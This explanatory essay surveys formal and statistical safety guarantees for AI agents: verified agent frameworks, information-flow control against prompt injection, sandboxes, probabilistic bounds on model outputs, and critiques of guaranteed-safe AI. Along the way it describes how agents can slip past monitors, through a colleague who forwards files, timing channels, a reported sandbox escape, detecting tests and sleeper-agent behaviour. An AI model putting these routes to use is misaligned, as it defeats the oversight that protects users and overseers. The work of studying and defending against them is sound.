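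A fault that no controller caused can also remove a fallback. In December 2025, an F-16 of the Thunderbirds display team crashed in California. Satam (2026) reports in *Turned Compressor Vanes Led to Loss of Thrust in Thunderbird F-16 Crash* that engine damage left it with too little thrust to stay in the air, and the pilot ejected. The Auto GCAS recovery and the Guardrails turn both assume an aircraft that can keep flying, but no command from a pilot, network or backup controller could have kept this one in the air indefinitely.

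The car in front of the wall is an unusually easy case because standing still is safe and the car can do it forever. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out, so guaranteeing its safety without a time limit would require keeping a landing site within reach. A walking robot that freezes in mid-step falls over. A ventilator has to keep breathing for its patient, and switching off an electricity grid violates the specification if the grid is required to keep supplying power. In these cases the backup controller has to perform part of the task, and engineers have to verify that it can.

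For some tasks, no design provides a fallback at every moment. A single-engine aircraft whose engine fails just after take-off may be too low to turn back and have nowhere to land ahead. A filter that required a safe fallback from every state would never let the aircraft take off. For it to fly, engineers must accept a short period without a fallback and bound the probability that the engine fails during that period. The bound holds whatever the policy does only if the policy cannot affect the engine's reliability or prolong the period.

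## Can a verified boundary constrain a software agent?

A software agent usually has an easier fallback than an aircraft, because refusing an action tends to leave things as they were. If a filter blocks an email, nobody receives it. An agent that has to stop halfway through moving a database is one exception, but for many tasks the backup controller can simply do nothing.

A language-model agent works in a loop. A program called an agent framework gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model replies with text that requests a tool call, the framework carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. The model only produces text, and all its effects on the world come through the framework. People wrote the framework in ordinary code, so the methods that worked for kernels and libraries should apply to it.

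### A proof that holds for any model

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats the language model the way the braking proof treated the car's policy. In the proof, the model is a procedure with no body that may return any value of a fixed type, Action. This type lists the kinds of action the framework accepts and the form of their arguments, such as "send" with an address and a text. The result therefore holds for any model, even one that is hostile or controlled by an attacker.

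The argument needs two facts, both of which the researchers prove in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

- **The abstract model is safe.** This model describes which events, such as reading a file or sending a message, each action can cause. No sequence of actions, however long, makes it produce an event that breaks the policy.
- **The detailed model refines the abstract one.** Every step of the detailed model of the framework matches a step of the abstract model, with the same action and a corresponding event. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

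By the soundness theorem, every event in the detailed model then obeys the policy, whatever actions the AI requests. Any run of the detailed model can be compared with a run of the abstract model on the same actions. Because of refinement, each detailed step has a matching abstract step. The abstract model is safe for every sequence of actions, so the detailed run is safe too. Dafny also checks executable code against the detailed model, and its compiler turns that code into Python.

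The trusted base includes the policy, the mapping between modelled and real events, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the AI model's text into an action. It also includes complete mediation, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. It excludes the AI model, its prompts and its training.

Verifiers have proved that some properties of small networks hold in every case, so Moon and Varshney go too far when they say that no method that works on the AI itself can give such a guarantee. Nobody has a comparable proof for a frontier language model, though.

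### What the researchers proved about PocketFlow

The method was applied to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code for building agents as graphs of connected steps. The verified interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only listed tools, and take no more than a set number of steps.

AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two applications, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework, but the framework is very small, and they leave larger ones such as LangChain to future work.

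One of the accepted specifications, for a document application, also failed to limit which documents the agent could open, as it was meant to. The researchers' template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the AI writing the specification could see the application's code, it left the tool-call field empty. The statement "every recorded tool call is on the list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic quality checks. When the researchers hid the code, the AI recorded document reads in the tool-call field, so the statement was no longer trivially true.

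### An agent that may write only to listed addresses

Suppose an agent has two kinds of action, read(file) and send(address, text), and may send mail only to addresses on a list L. When the agent tries to send a message, the framework checks the address. If it is on L, the framework sends the message and adds the address to a log. Otherwise it does nothing.

The invariant is that every address in the log is in L. It holds at the start because the log is empty. Reading a file leaves the log unchanged, and so does a refused message. An accepted message adds an address that the framework has just found in L. The invariant therefore holds after any number of actions.

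The proof does not depend on the text of the message, so it covers every text the agent could write. If a message can have up to 10,000 bytes, the number of possible texts has 24,083 digits. But for the same reason, the proof does not rule out the agent sending a confidential file or a persuasive lie to a listed address.

The framework could also inspect the text. Blocking any message that contains a particular password would be easy, but recognising every translation, paraphrase or encoding of a secret would be hard. Checking whether a message is true would be harder still. "The meeting is at three" may be true today and false tomorrow, so a rule based only on the text cannot block it exactly when it is false. If the framework could also read the calendar, it could check the stated time against it, or insert the time itself and let the agent choose only the recipient.

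A boundary can enforce a property if the framework can compute it from the requested action and its own records, as it can with a message's recipient, its size and the number of messages sent so far. The framework can't compute whether a message deceives or manipulates its reader, because that depends on what the words mean to that person and on facts the framework doesn't have. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and non-deception outside the scope of their method for this reason.

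### Tracking where the text came from

Secrecy falls between these two groups. A framework cannot reliably recognise a secret from a message's text, but it can track which files the agent has read, a technique called information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft.

In FIDES, a confidentiality label lists the people who may read a piece of data. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read anything derived from both. Nobody can say exactly which inputs influenced which words of a model's output, so the simplest version of FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model has seen. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the recipients against the label.

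For the mail agent, adding labels changes some of the outcomes:

| What the agent tries to send | List of addresses only | List and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Any message to an unlisted address | Blocked | Blocked |
| A secret file to a listed person who may not read it | Sent | Blocked |
| A paraphrase of that file to the same person | Sent | Blocked |
| A harmless greeting to the same person, after reading the file | Sent | Blocked |
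| An invented claim to a listed person who may read everything the agent has seen | Sent | Sent |

The greeting illustrates the drawback of this caution. FIDES reduces this drawback by storing restricted data in variables, which the main model can pass to a tool without receiving their contents.

FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email. The policy blocks any consequential action that untrusted text may have influenced. If the main model needs information from an untrusted email, it can query a second model that has no tools. An answer limited to yes or no gives the attacker at most one bit of influence.

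CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows a similar design. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan based on the user's request, while a second model processes untrusted data and cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both systems to a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

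With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark, and CaMeL stopped nearly all of them. However, Costa and colleagues proved only a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if an agent queries a public weather service only when a confidential file mentions a merger, whoever runs the service could learn about the merger without receiving any text from the file. CaMeL has a further weakness, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), because its plans use a subset of Python, and features such as exceptions make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow.

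The labels also have to be right. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) considers an agent that must send the public part of a report to Alice, once. A core program with proofs in Lean checks the text's label, the tool that produced the text, the recipient and the number of attempts. It rejects the full report and any second attempt, even if the first failed. But the "public" label comes from a function that is supposed to remove the private fields. If that function leaves a secret in, the core will let the secret through.

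Policies can also have unintended effects. In another example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent is allowed to delete two files, A and B, once each. The framework checks the permission to delete B first, then the permission to delete A. Suppose someone widens the permission for B to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

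### Monitors with rules but no proof

Rule-based monitors are easier to set up. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the monitor asks the user to confirm.

The evidence for AgentSpec consists of measured success rates. AgentSpec stopped more than 90 per cent of unsafe code runs in one test set. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for household-robot tasks caught 71 per cent of the risky cases. Like other test results, these figures are weak evidence of how AgentSpec would perform against an attacker who looks for gaps. One of AgentSpec's available responses is to have a language model re-examine the plan, in which case the outcome again depends on a model.

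Such rules have the same difficulty with meaning as a verified boundary. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested AgentSpec with three rules, against deleting files, uploading data and opening system files. The failures it studied included agents drifting from their role or rewriting their goal, which they can do without triggering any of these rules.

### Outputs that carry a proof

Some properties of content can be defined exactly, and for these a boundary can require a proof with each output. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a hand-written verifier that the answer is correct.

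Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a model answers 6 for 30 and 42, and gives 3 and −2 as its proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so no larger common divisor exists. The verifier would reject any wrong answer, whatever numbers the model gave as proof.

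| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier is guaranteed to reject wrong answers for every input and every model, however capable, but the model's ability to produce a valid proof is guaranteed only on average over a stated distribution of inputs. This is good for safety because when the model fails, the user gets no accepted answer rather than a wrong one.

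Current training methods need a separate model for each kind of task, and someone must first write a verifier for that kind of task. In the mail example, the framework could require a proof for a claim such as "6 is the greatest common divisor", and perhaps for the total of a set of invoices. It could not require a proof for "this supplier is reliable", because nobody has a formal definition of a reliable supplier.

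### Effects that go around the boundary

A sandbox's guarantee depends on complete mediation, which means that every way out passes through the monitor around the sandbox. Kang and Kim point out that a sandbox replaces a claim about the program inside it with this claim about the monitor. Tests alone cannot establish complete mediation, and the sandbox from which AI agents escaped at OpenAI in July 2026 had been tested but not proved. If the ways out are few enough to list, engineers can check directly that each one passes through the monitor.

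Whether they can make such a list depends on the tools. The effect of a tool that sends one message to one address is easy to describe, but the effects of a tool that runs any command depend on the command, which can start a script that opens files and network connections. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee is then only as strong as whatever restricts the command itself. Many coding agents need this kind of tool. *Kairos* (2026) notes that tool-call monitors cover only the actions an agent declares, and moves the check to the point where data enters or leaves the system.

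*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach from Google DeepMind. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back the command's network requests and records its requests to the operating system. It uses this record to work out which data went where, and makes the command's effects permanent only if the policy allows them. For example, Tether lets an agent upload a harmless report, but blocks the same upload command if the agent has since copied a confidential inventory into the report. The researchers proved in Lean that their policy of 24 rules has seven safety properties for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never reaches the model.

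On two benchmarks of coding agents, Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands:

| Monitor | Attacks stopped, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether, because it includes only runs in which Tether could trace every action. The false alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If one run in 10,000 were an attack, Tether would block about 465 harmless runs for every attack it stopped. Some of the false alarms in the comparison came from commands that search every file in a folder. Tether can detect that such a command opened a secret file, but not whether the agent used the contents.

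Sistla and colleagues also estimate that no formal monitor could help in 28.2 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other. In those runs, someone or something would have to interpret the content, for instance to notice malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit.

An agent can also get around the boundary through people. The mail agent cannot write to an outsider, but it can ask a listed colleague to forward a file without violating the framework's policy. Engineers can shorten the list of addresses or require approval for certain messages, but a proof about the framework cannot cover how the colleague responds.

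### How far down the proof must go

The framework depends on the code for each tool, the Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware. A fault in any of these could let an agent bypass the framework, even if the framework itself is correct. Moon and Varshney verify only the framework and recommend ordinary sandboxing beneath it. As a reason for caution about sandboxing, they cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in April 2026 that could give a user extra privileges and had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

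Tether moves the boundary lower, but its trusted base is still large. It includes the Linux kernel, the tool that traces requests, the file-system layer, the network proxy and the code that infers data flows. Tests exposed gaps in the inference code, and the researchers fixed them. The Lean proofs could not have revealed these gaps because the proofs start from the inferred actions.

The proof has to cover whatever stops the agent from acting except through the boundary. That part can be small, so engineers may not need to verify all of Linux and Python, which would be an enormous task. In the helicopter experiments, seL4 kept attackers inside a Linux partition even though they had full control of it. Engineers could put an agent and all its tools in a partition like that, and put a small verified gate in a second partition that has the only network connection. A flaw like Copy Fail might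 then give the agent control of its own Linux system, but it would not open another way out. Engineers would still have to trust the hardware and any unverified driver that the gate uses.

This arrangement works for the list of addresses, because the gate itself can check the recipient and send the message. Labels are harder to preserve. An agent that controls its own Linux system could tamper with any records kept there, so the gate could not use them to determine which file a message came from. It would have only its own record of what it had passed into the partition, and would have to treat every outgoing message as if it contained everything the gate had passed in. An agent that had received one secret file could then write only to people allowed to read that file, until someone wiped the partition and started again.

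## What can statistics guarantee when there is no proof?

A verified boundary can stop an agent from writing to an unlisted address, but it cannot ensure that the messages the agent does send are harmless. Where nobody can prove a property, engineers can still run the system on a sample of cases and calculate how often it might fail. Moon and Varshney call this a distributional guarantee. It covers untested cases, which a list of passed tests does not, but it is weaker than a proof because it holds only on average over a stated distribution of inputs.

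### After a run without failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.3 per cent. To claim fewer than one failure in a billion hours, engineers need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 100,000 machines nearly three and a half years of non-stop operation. The 30 billion miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for would take a billion hours at 30 miles per hour, so 95 per cent confidence would require about 90 billion miles.

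The Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, also handles runs with failures. If k of n trials fail, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 2.5 per cent, and the lower limit is the rate at which the chance of k or more is 2.5 per cent. Statisticians call the interval exact because intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, for any true rate and any sample size. With no failures in 50 trials, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1 per cent.

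Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, that they come from the same distribution as later use, and that the system does not change. Testers must also choose the number of trials in advance, since otherwise they could stop as soon as the result looked good.

Testing new networks until one passes causes a similar problem. If developers test 20 networks whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one completes a clean run. They need to test the chosen network again on fresh cases, or require a higher confidence level for each candidate. Proofs don't need this correction, because a proof from a sound verifier is valid however many networks the developers discarded.

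### The driverless record

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

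Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven almost that far. It reports more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three fatalities over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be weak evidence of how much lower the cars' fatality rate is than that of human drivers.

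Less severe crashes are more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. For the miles up to March 2026, Waymo's dashboard shows 94 per cent fewer of these serious crashes, a difference of 47. That implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. An exact interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if the estimate for human drivers is right, the reduction is about 82 per cent even at the upper end.

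This is good evidence that the cars are safer than people on the roads they use, but it falls far short of showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours. At 25 miles per hour, 270 million miles takes about 11 million hours, and even no failures in that time would rule out only rates above one failure in 3.6 million hours. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. Miles driven with older software count only if the current version is at least as safe.

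### How wrong might the next prediction be?

Conformal prediction uses a sample to put a limit on the error of a single new prediction. The taxiing aircraft, for example, needed a limit on the error of its vision network. Suppose engineers run the network on 99 images for which they know the aircraft's true position, and rank the 99 errors by size. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the 95th smallest of the earlier errors, which the engineers can use as their limit without knowing how the network works.

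The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 100 images were equally likely to arrive in any order. Successive frames from one camera violate this assumption because their errors tend to persist. Engineers can instead treat each complete taxi run as one example and rank the largest error from each run, but then they need 99 runs.

The 5 per cent is also an average over all images. If 5 per cent of them show a wet runway, the limit could fail on all of those images and hold on the rest.

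A related method, conformal risk control, chooses a system's settings so that its error rate stays below a target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applied it to language models. At strict targets, 47 of the 51 certifications from one version of the method came from a single task, producing data in JSON, a rigid format. With a target of 10 per cent or less, the method certified almost nothing in question answering or classification.

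### Bounds on what a language model will write

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it picks each token at random, according to a list of probabilities. Anyone who has the weights can compute those probabilities, so the probability of any given answer can be calculated exactly. Suppose a search finds that a model answers a prompt with "No" 90 per cent of the time and with a private email address 7 per cent of the time, and leaves the other 3 per cent unexplored. The probability of an acceptable answer then lies between 90 and 93 per cent. This bound is sound and needs no confidence level. Someone who only sampled ten answers would have about a 48 per cent chance of missing the leak.

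Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) automate this search in *BEAVER*. Their program always works next on the most probable response it has not yet settled, and its bounds are sound whenever it stops. To cover many prompts, they compute bounds for each prompt in a random sample, then use a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of prompts that are "risky", meaning the model breaks the rule more than 10 per cent of the time.

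*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) presents C3LLM, which samples whole conversations. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for describing distributions of prompts, which can include pictures. The table gives their main results, all at 95 per cent confidence.

| Tool and property | Inputs | Models | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
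| BEAVER: the response contains none of 3,294 leaked email addresses | 300 prompts that combine requests with adversarial instructions | Five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters | At least 42% of prompts are risky for every model |
| BEAVER: completed code breaks none of a security checker's rules | 300 prompts of the same kind | The same five | At least 27% are risky for every model |
| BEAVER: a classifier does not rate the text as toxic | 300 prompts of the same kind | The same five | At least 14% are risky for the best model, and at least 83% for each of the worst three |
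| C3LLM: no reply gives away dangerous chemical, biological or hacking information | 50 conversations for each scenario and style of attack | Six, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 | Median failure rates range from 0–7% (Nova Premier) to 72–94% (DeepSeek-R1), both on hacking |
| Lumos: the model recognises that a right turn is possible | 200 simulated street scenes for each type of weather | Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL is right in 78–88% of clear scenes and 3–10% of rainy ones |

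These models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the figures are useful mainly for judging the methods. All three tools are better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. C3LLM's lowest result, 0 to 7 per cent, is the range you get from 50 conversations with no failures. Getting the upper limit below one in a thousand would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure.

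When BEAVER certifies a prompt as safe, this means only that the model follows the rule at least 90 per cent of the time. On the toxicity task, it certified 142 of the 300 prompts as safe for the smallest model. Although responses had at most 32 tokens, the search left an average of between 21 and 39 per cent of the probability unresolved, depending on the model. To prove a failure rate below one in a million, it would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. The number of possible responses also grows exponentially with length, and useful answers are often hundreds of tokens long.

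Sound bounds are already useful for exposing rare failures. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) asked a small Llama model for the best ways to rob a bank. At one setting, sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 10 per cent for their probability. With the same amount of computation, the paper's method searched for answers that looked likely to turn harmful and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones it found. This proved that the model gives a harmful answer at least 1.3 times in a million. The search relies on a guess about which answers will turn harmful, but a bad guess only weakens the bound, because each harmful answer found adds a known probability. The method can never show that a model is safe, because it counts only the harmful answers it finds.

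A bound also depends on how the model's answers are sampled. Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with BEAVER to measure how often Qwen-3 (4B) keeps email addresses private. Over all the answers the model could give, the average lower and upper bounds were 52 and 76 per cent. With the model's default settings and one sampled answer per prompt, the interval was 94 to 99 per cent. Both results can be correct because the default settings exclude many of the less likely answers, but anyone who downloads the model can change those settings.

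Every figure here also relies on an automatic judge, such as a toxicity classifier or another language model. The Lumos result for right turns in the rain shows that deciding what counts as unsafe is also difficult. Chaudhary and colleagues call the wrong answers a critical safety failure, but the road was clear and the model was refusing to turn, so it was too cautious. Llava's braking results are more worrying. In clear weather it was right in only 19 to 30 per cent of scenes, and in one it advised driving on towards a barrier.

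Wadhwa and colleagues also found a problem with judging a model by its written reasoning. They looked at reasoning models' draft code that had passed the security check. For 22 per cent of these drafts from one model and 49 per cent from another, the final answer still had more than a 10 per cent chance of breaking a rule.

### A cautious view over many theories

The methods described so far estimate how often a system fails across many cases. A safety filter has to assess whether the next action is dangerous, perhaps in a situation that has never come up before. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bound for this purpose. The system gives a weight to each of many theories of how the world works. A theory's weight rises when it predicts new observations well and falls when it doesn't. Each theory also gives a probability that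 the proposed action will cause harm. The filter takes the highest of these probabilities among the theories that are still plausible, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

The theorem gives how unlikely a theory must be before the filter can ignore it. The filter ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the filter never discards the true theory. As long as the true theory is kept, the highest probability of harm among the kept theories is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

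The proof resembles the one for supermartingales in controllers. The inverse of the true theory's weight, 1/w, never rises on average as evidence arrives, because the true theory generates that evidence. The chance that 1/w ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps more than a fraction δ of its initial weight, which is enough to stay on the list.

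Suppose a car has three theories about its brakes, which began with equal weights:

| Theory | Weight now | Probability of a crash if the car accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes are sound | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Brakes are worn | 0.09 | 5% |
| Brakes are about to fail | 0.01 | 60% |

The weighted average is about 1.1 per cent. For a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability, α must be below 0.017. With α just under this value, the filter can exclude the third theory, and the bound is 5 per cent. For 99 per cent, α must be below 0.0033, so the third theory stays and the bound rises to 60 per cent.

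With more theories, each starts with less weight, so α has to be smaller and the filter keeps more of the far-fetched ones. Bengio and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards, in which too large a reward causes an explosion. A 95 per cent guarantee in this game requires α to be below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the filter prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the player earned little. When α was large, the filter usually underestimated the danger of risky actions.

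The theorem also assumes that the truth is among the theories considered. If no theory allows for brakes that fade when hot, the filter can be wrong with high confidence. Evidence would then favour the theories closest to the truth overall, which may still be badly wrong about the probability of harm.

Even a complete set of theories may contain some that no past evidence can separate. One theory might predict harm itself, while another predicts only that a sensor will record harm. Their predictions match until something interferes with the sensor. A cautious filter keeps both theories, so if tampering is harm under the first theory, the filter can block tampering the first time it is attempted.

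The theorem needs exact weights, which take too much computation for any realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, but the estimates will contain errors, which an agent might learn to exploit. They list this among six open problems, along with excessive caution and the difficulty of turning a rule in ordinary language into a probability of harm. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing a system called Scientist AI along similar lines. The 2024 framework for guaranteed-safe AI, which Bengio co-wrote, allows probabilistic guarantees, but this guarantee would depend on solving those problems.

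### Attackers, new conditions and models that recognise tests

Statistical bounds have a weakness even when an attacker sends only the kinds of prompts that testers used. If testers see no failures in n prompts, the true failure rate may still be as high as 3/n. At that rate, an attacker who sends another n prompts has a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure.

Real attackers also choose their prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) computes an upper limit on the share of malicious inputs that a guardrail misses. It openly assumes that the malicious examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. But someone who finds one prompt that gets through can send it a thousand times, and the guardrail may miss all thousand. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a calibration set to bound the risk of unsafe text, but an attacker has no reason to send only prompts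 like those the set represents.

Conditions can change without an attacker. Qwen2-VL's results on right turns would have looked tolerable to anyone who tested it only in clear weather. Small changes matter most when the certified failure rate is low. Suppose a system fails on one input in a thousand, and then 1 per cent of its inputs come from a new kind of situation in which it always fails. Its failure rate rises to about 1.1 per cent, 11 times the original rate. Engineers can allow for such changes if they know how large the shift may be, but that limit is another assumption they cannot check from the sample.

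Models that can recognise a test pose a harder problem. Dalrymple and colleagues warned that running more tests of the same kind then adds only false confidence. Some recent models write that they suspect they are being tested. This does not establish that they act differently when they do not suspect a test, but researchers have trained models, called "sleeper agents", to behave differently in deployment. In experiments cited by Moon and Varshney, standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. BEAVER's exact bounds do not solve the problem either, because they apply to the prompts that testers supply, and those prompts may look like tests.

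Samples from real use avoid this difficulty. Waymo's crash record comes from its cars' ordinary work on public roads, so there is no separate test for the cars to detect. Developers could also review a random sample of a model's real conversations and estimate its failure rate for that period. However, they would learn of any harm only after it had happened, and a model that would cause harm only when a rare opportunity arose could behave well in every conversation they reviewed.

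## Where do the world model and the specification fail?

A proof can rule out failures too rare to appear in any sample, if the world model allows for them and the specification forbids them. A few lines of algebra meet both conditions for a car and a wall. Critics doubt that anyone can meet them for the harms that people most fear from AI.

### The case against

Andrew Dickson's forecast about AI and theorem proving turned out too pessimistic, but his objections about the physical world are stronger. The first is that a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from written rules, and nobody has a complete set of written rules for biology or for a machine in use. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had checked its onboard software with a formal tool, but Dickson points out, in a passage quoted in Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed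 Safe AI*, that the guarantee covered only the program's internal workings, not the landing. A short circuit could still have stopped the computer. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

Dickson's second objection is that the harms people worry about are too complex to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus will do to a person would mean simulating the virus and the body together, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead if someone posts it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know in advance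 whose mind to model.

The third objection is that even a perfect model needs data on its starting state. Researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of a whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about a million times as much.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis and likes formal methods, argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The most ambitious proposals are far beyond present science. Building a DNA synthesiser that proves each sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The modest proposals, such as using AI to write verified software, are good ideas but don't replace work on AI itself, because machine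 learning will still outperform explicit software at some tasks and somebody has to deal with the risks of the learned systems. Restricting AI to being a tool doesn't help much either, since a user can ask the tool for the best next action and put that request in a loop.

In a later comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI to argue that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds has also bet $10,000 against $1,000 from one of the framework's co-authors. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has made at least three copies of a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked. If someone does, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it.

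### What the replies answer

Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model only has to be right about what it rules out. A model in which a temperature stays below 50 can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. The braking proof likewise assumed that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², so nobody had to measure the state of each brake pad.

Using bounds is a good answer to the objection about starting data, wherever bounds are enough. It partly answers the objection about symbols, because the proof then applies to any real system that stays within the bounds. But the bounds must be true, and tight enough to prove something useful. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that researchers can find such bounds "risible". Ammann's own example doesn't settle whether they can. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, and the hardest part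 to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann notes that nobody has a certified limit on the approximation's error.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a whole class of human behaviour. This answers the objection that nobody can model a mind, as long as there is a known limit on what people can do. A pedestrian, for example, can step into the road at any moment but can't run at 20 m/s. There is no comparable limit on what a reader might do after reading a persuasive message, and Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots.

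Ammann suggests a way to limit an AI's influence on the people who use its answers. If the AI must prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists, it can only give that solution or decline, a one-bit choice. One reader took this to assume that people are safe from any manipulation of fewer than N bits, and pointed out that nobody knows N. Over twenty questions, the AI can choose among about a million patterns of answering and declining. The time it takes to respond to each one could also carry information.

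The reply to Dickson's second objection is that many useful properties are narrow. Omohundro wrote in the same discussion that, under the 2023 proposal with Tegmark, a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser makes nothing else. No machine would have to work out which DNA is safe. Ammann describes a more ambitious check of whether any protein encoded by a virus could get the virus into a human cell. This would need a model of a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius, not of a whole body. It would also block some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is too hard at present.

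So Dickson was wrong that protection against dangerous DNA always requires a simulated human. But the objection still applies to one of the framework's own examples. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound, using a model of how molecular structures relate to disease. Checking for cell entry would not be enough, because their specification also covers toxic chemicals. An approved list would remove the need to model the biology, but researchers would have to wait for the board to approve each new sequence.

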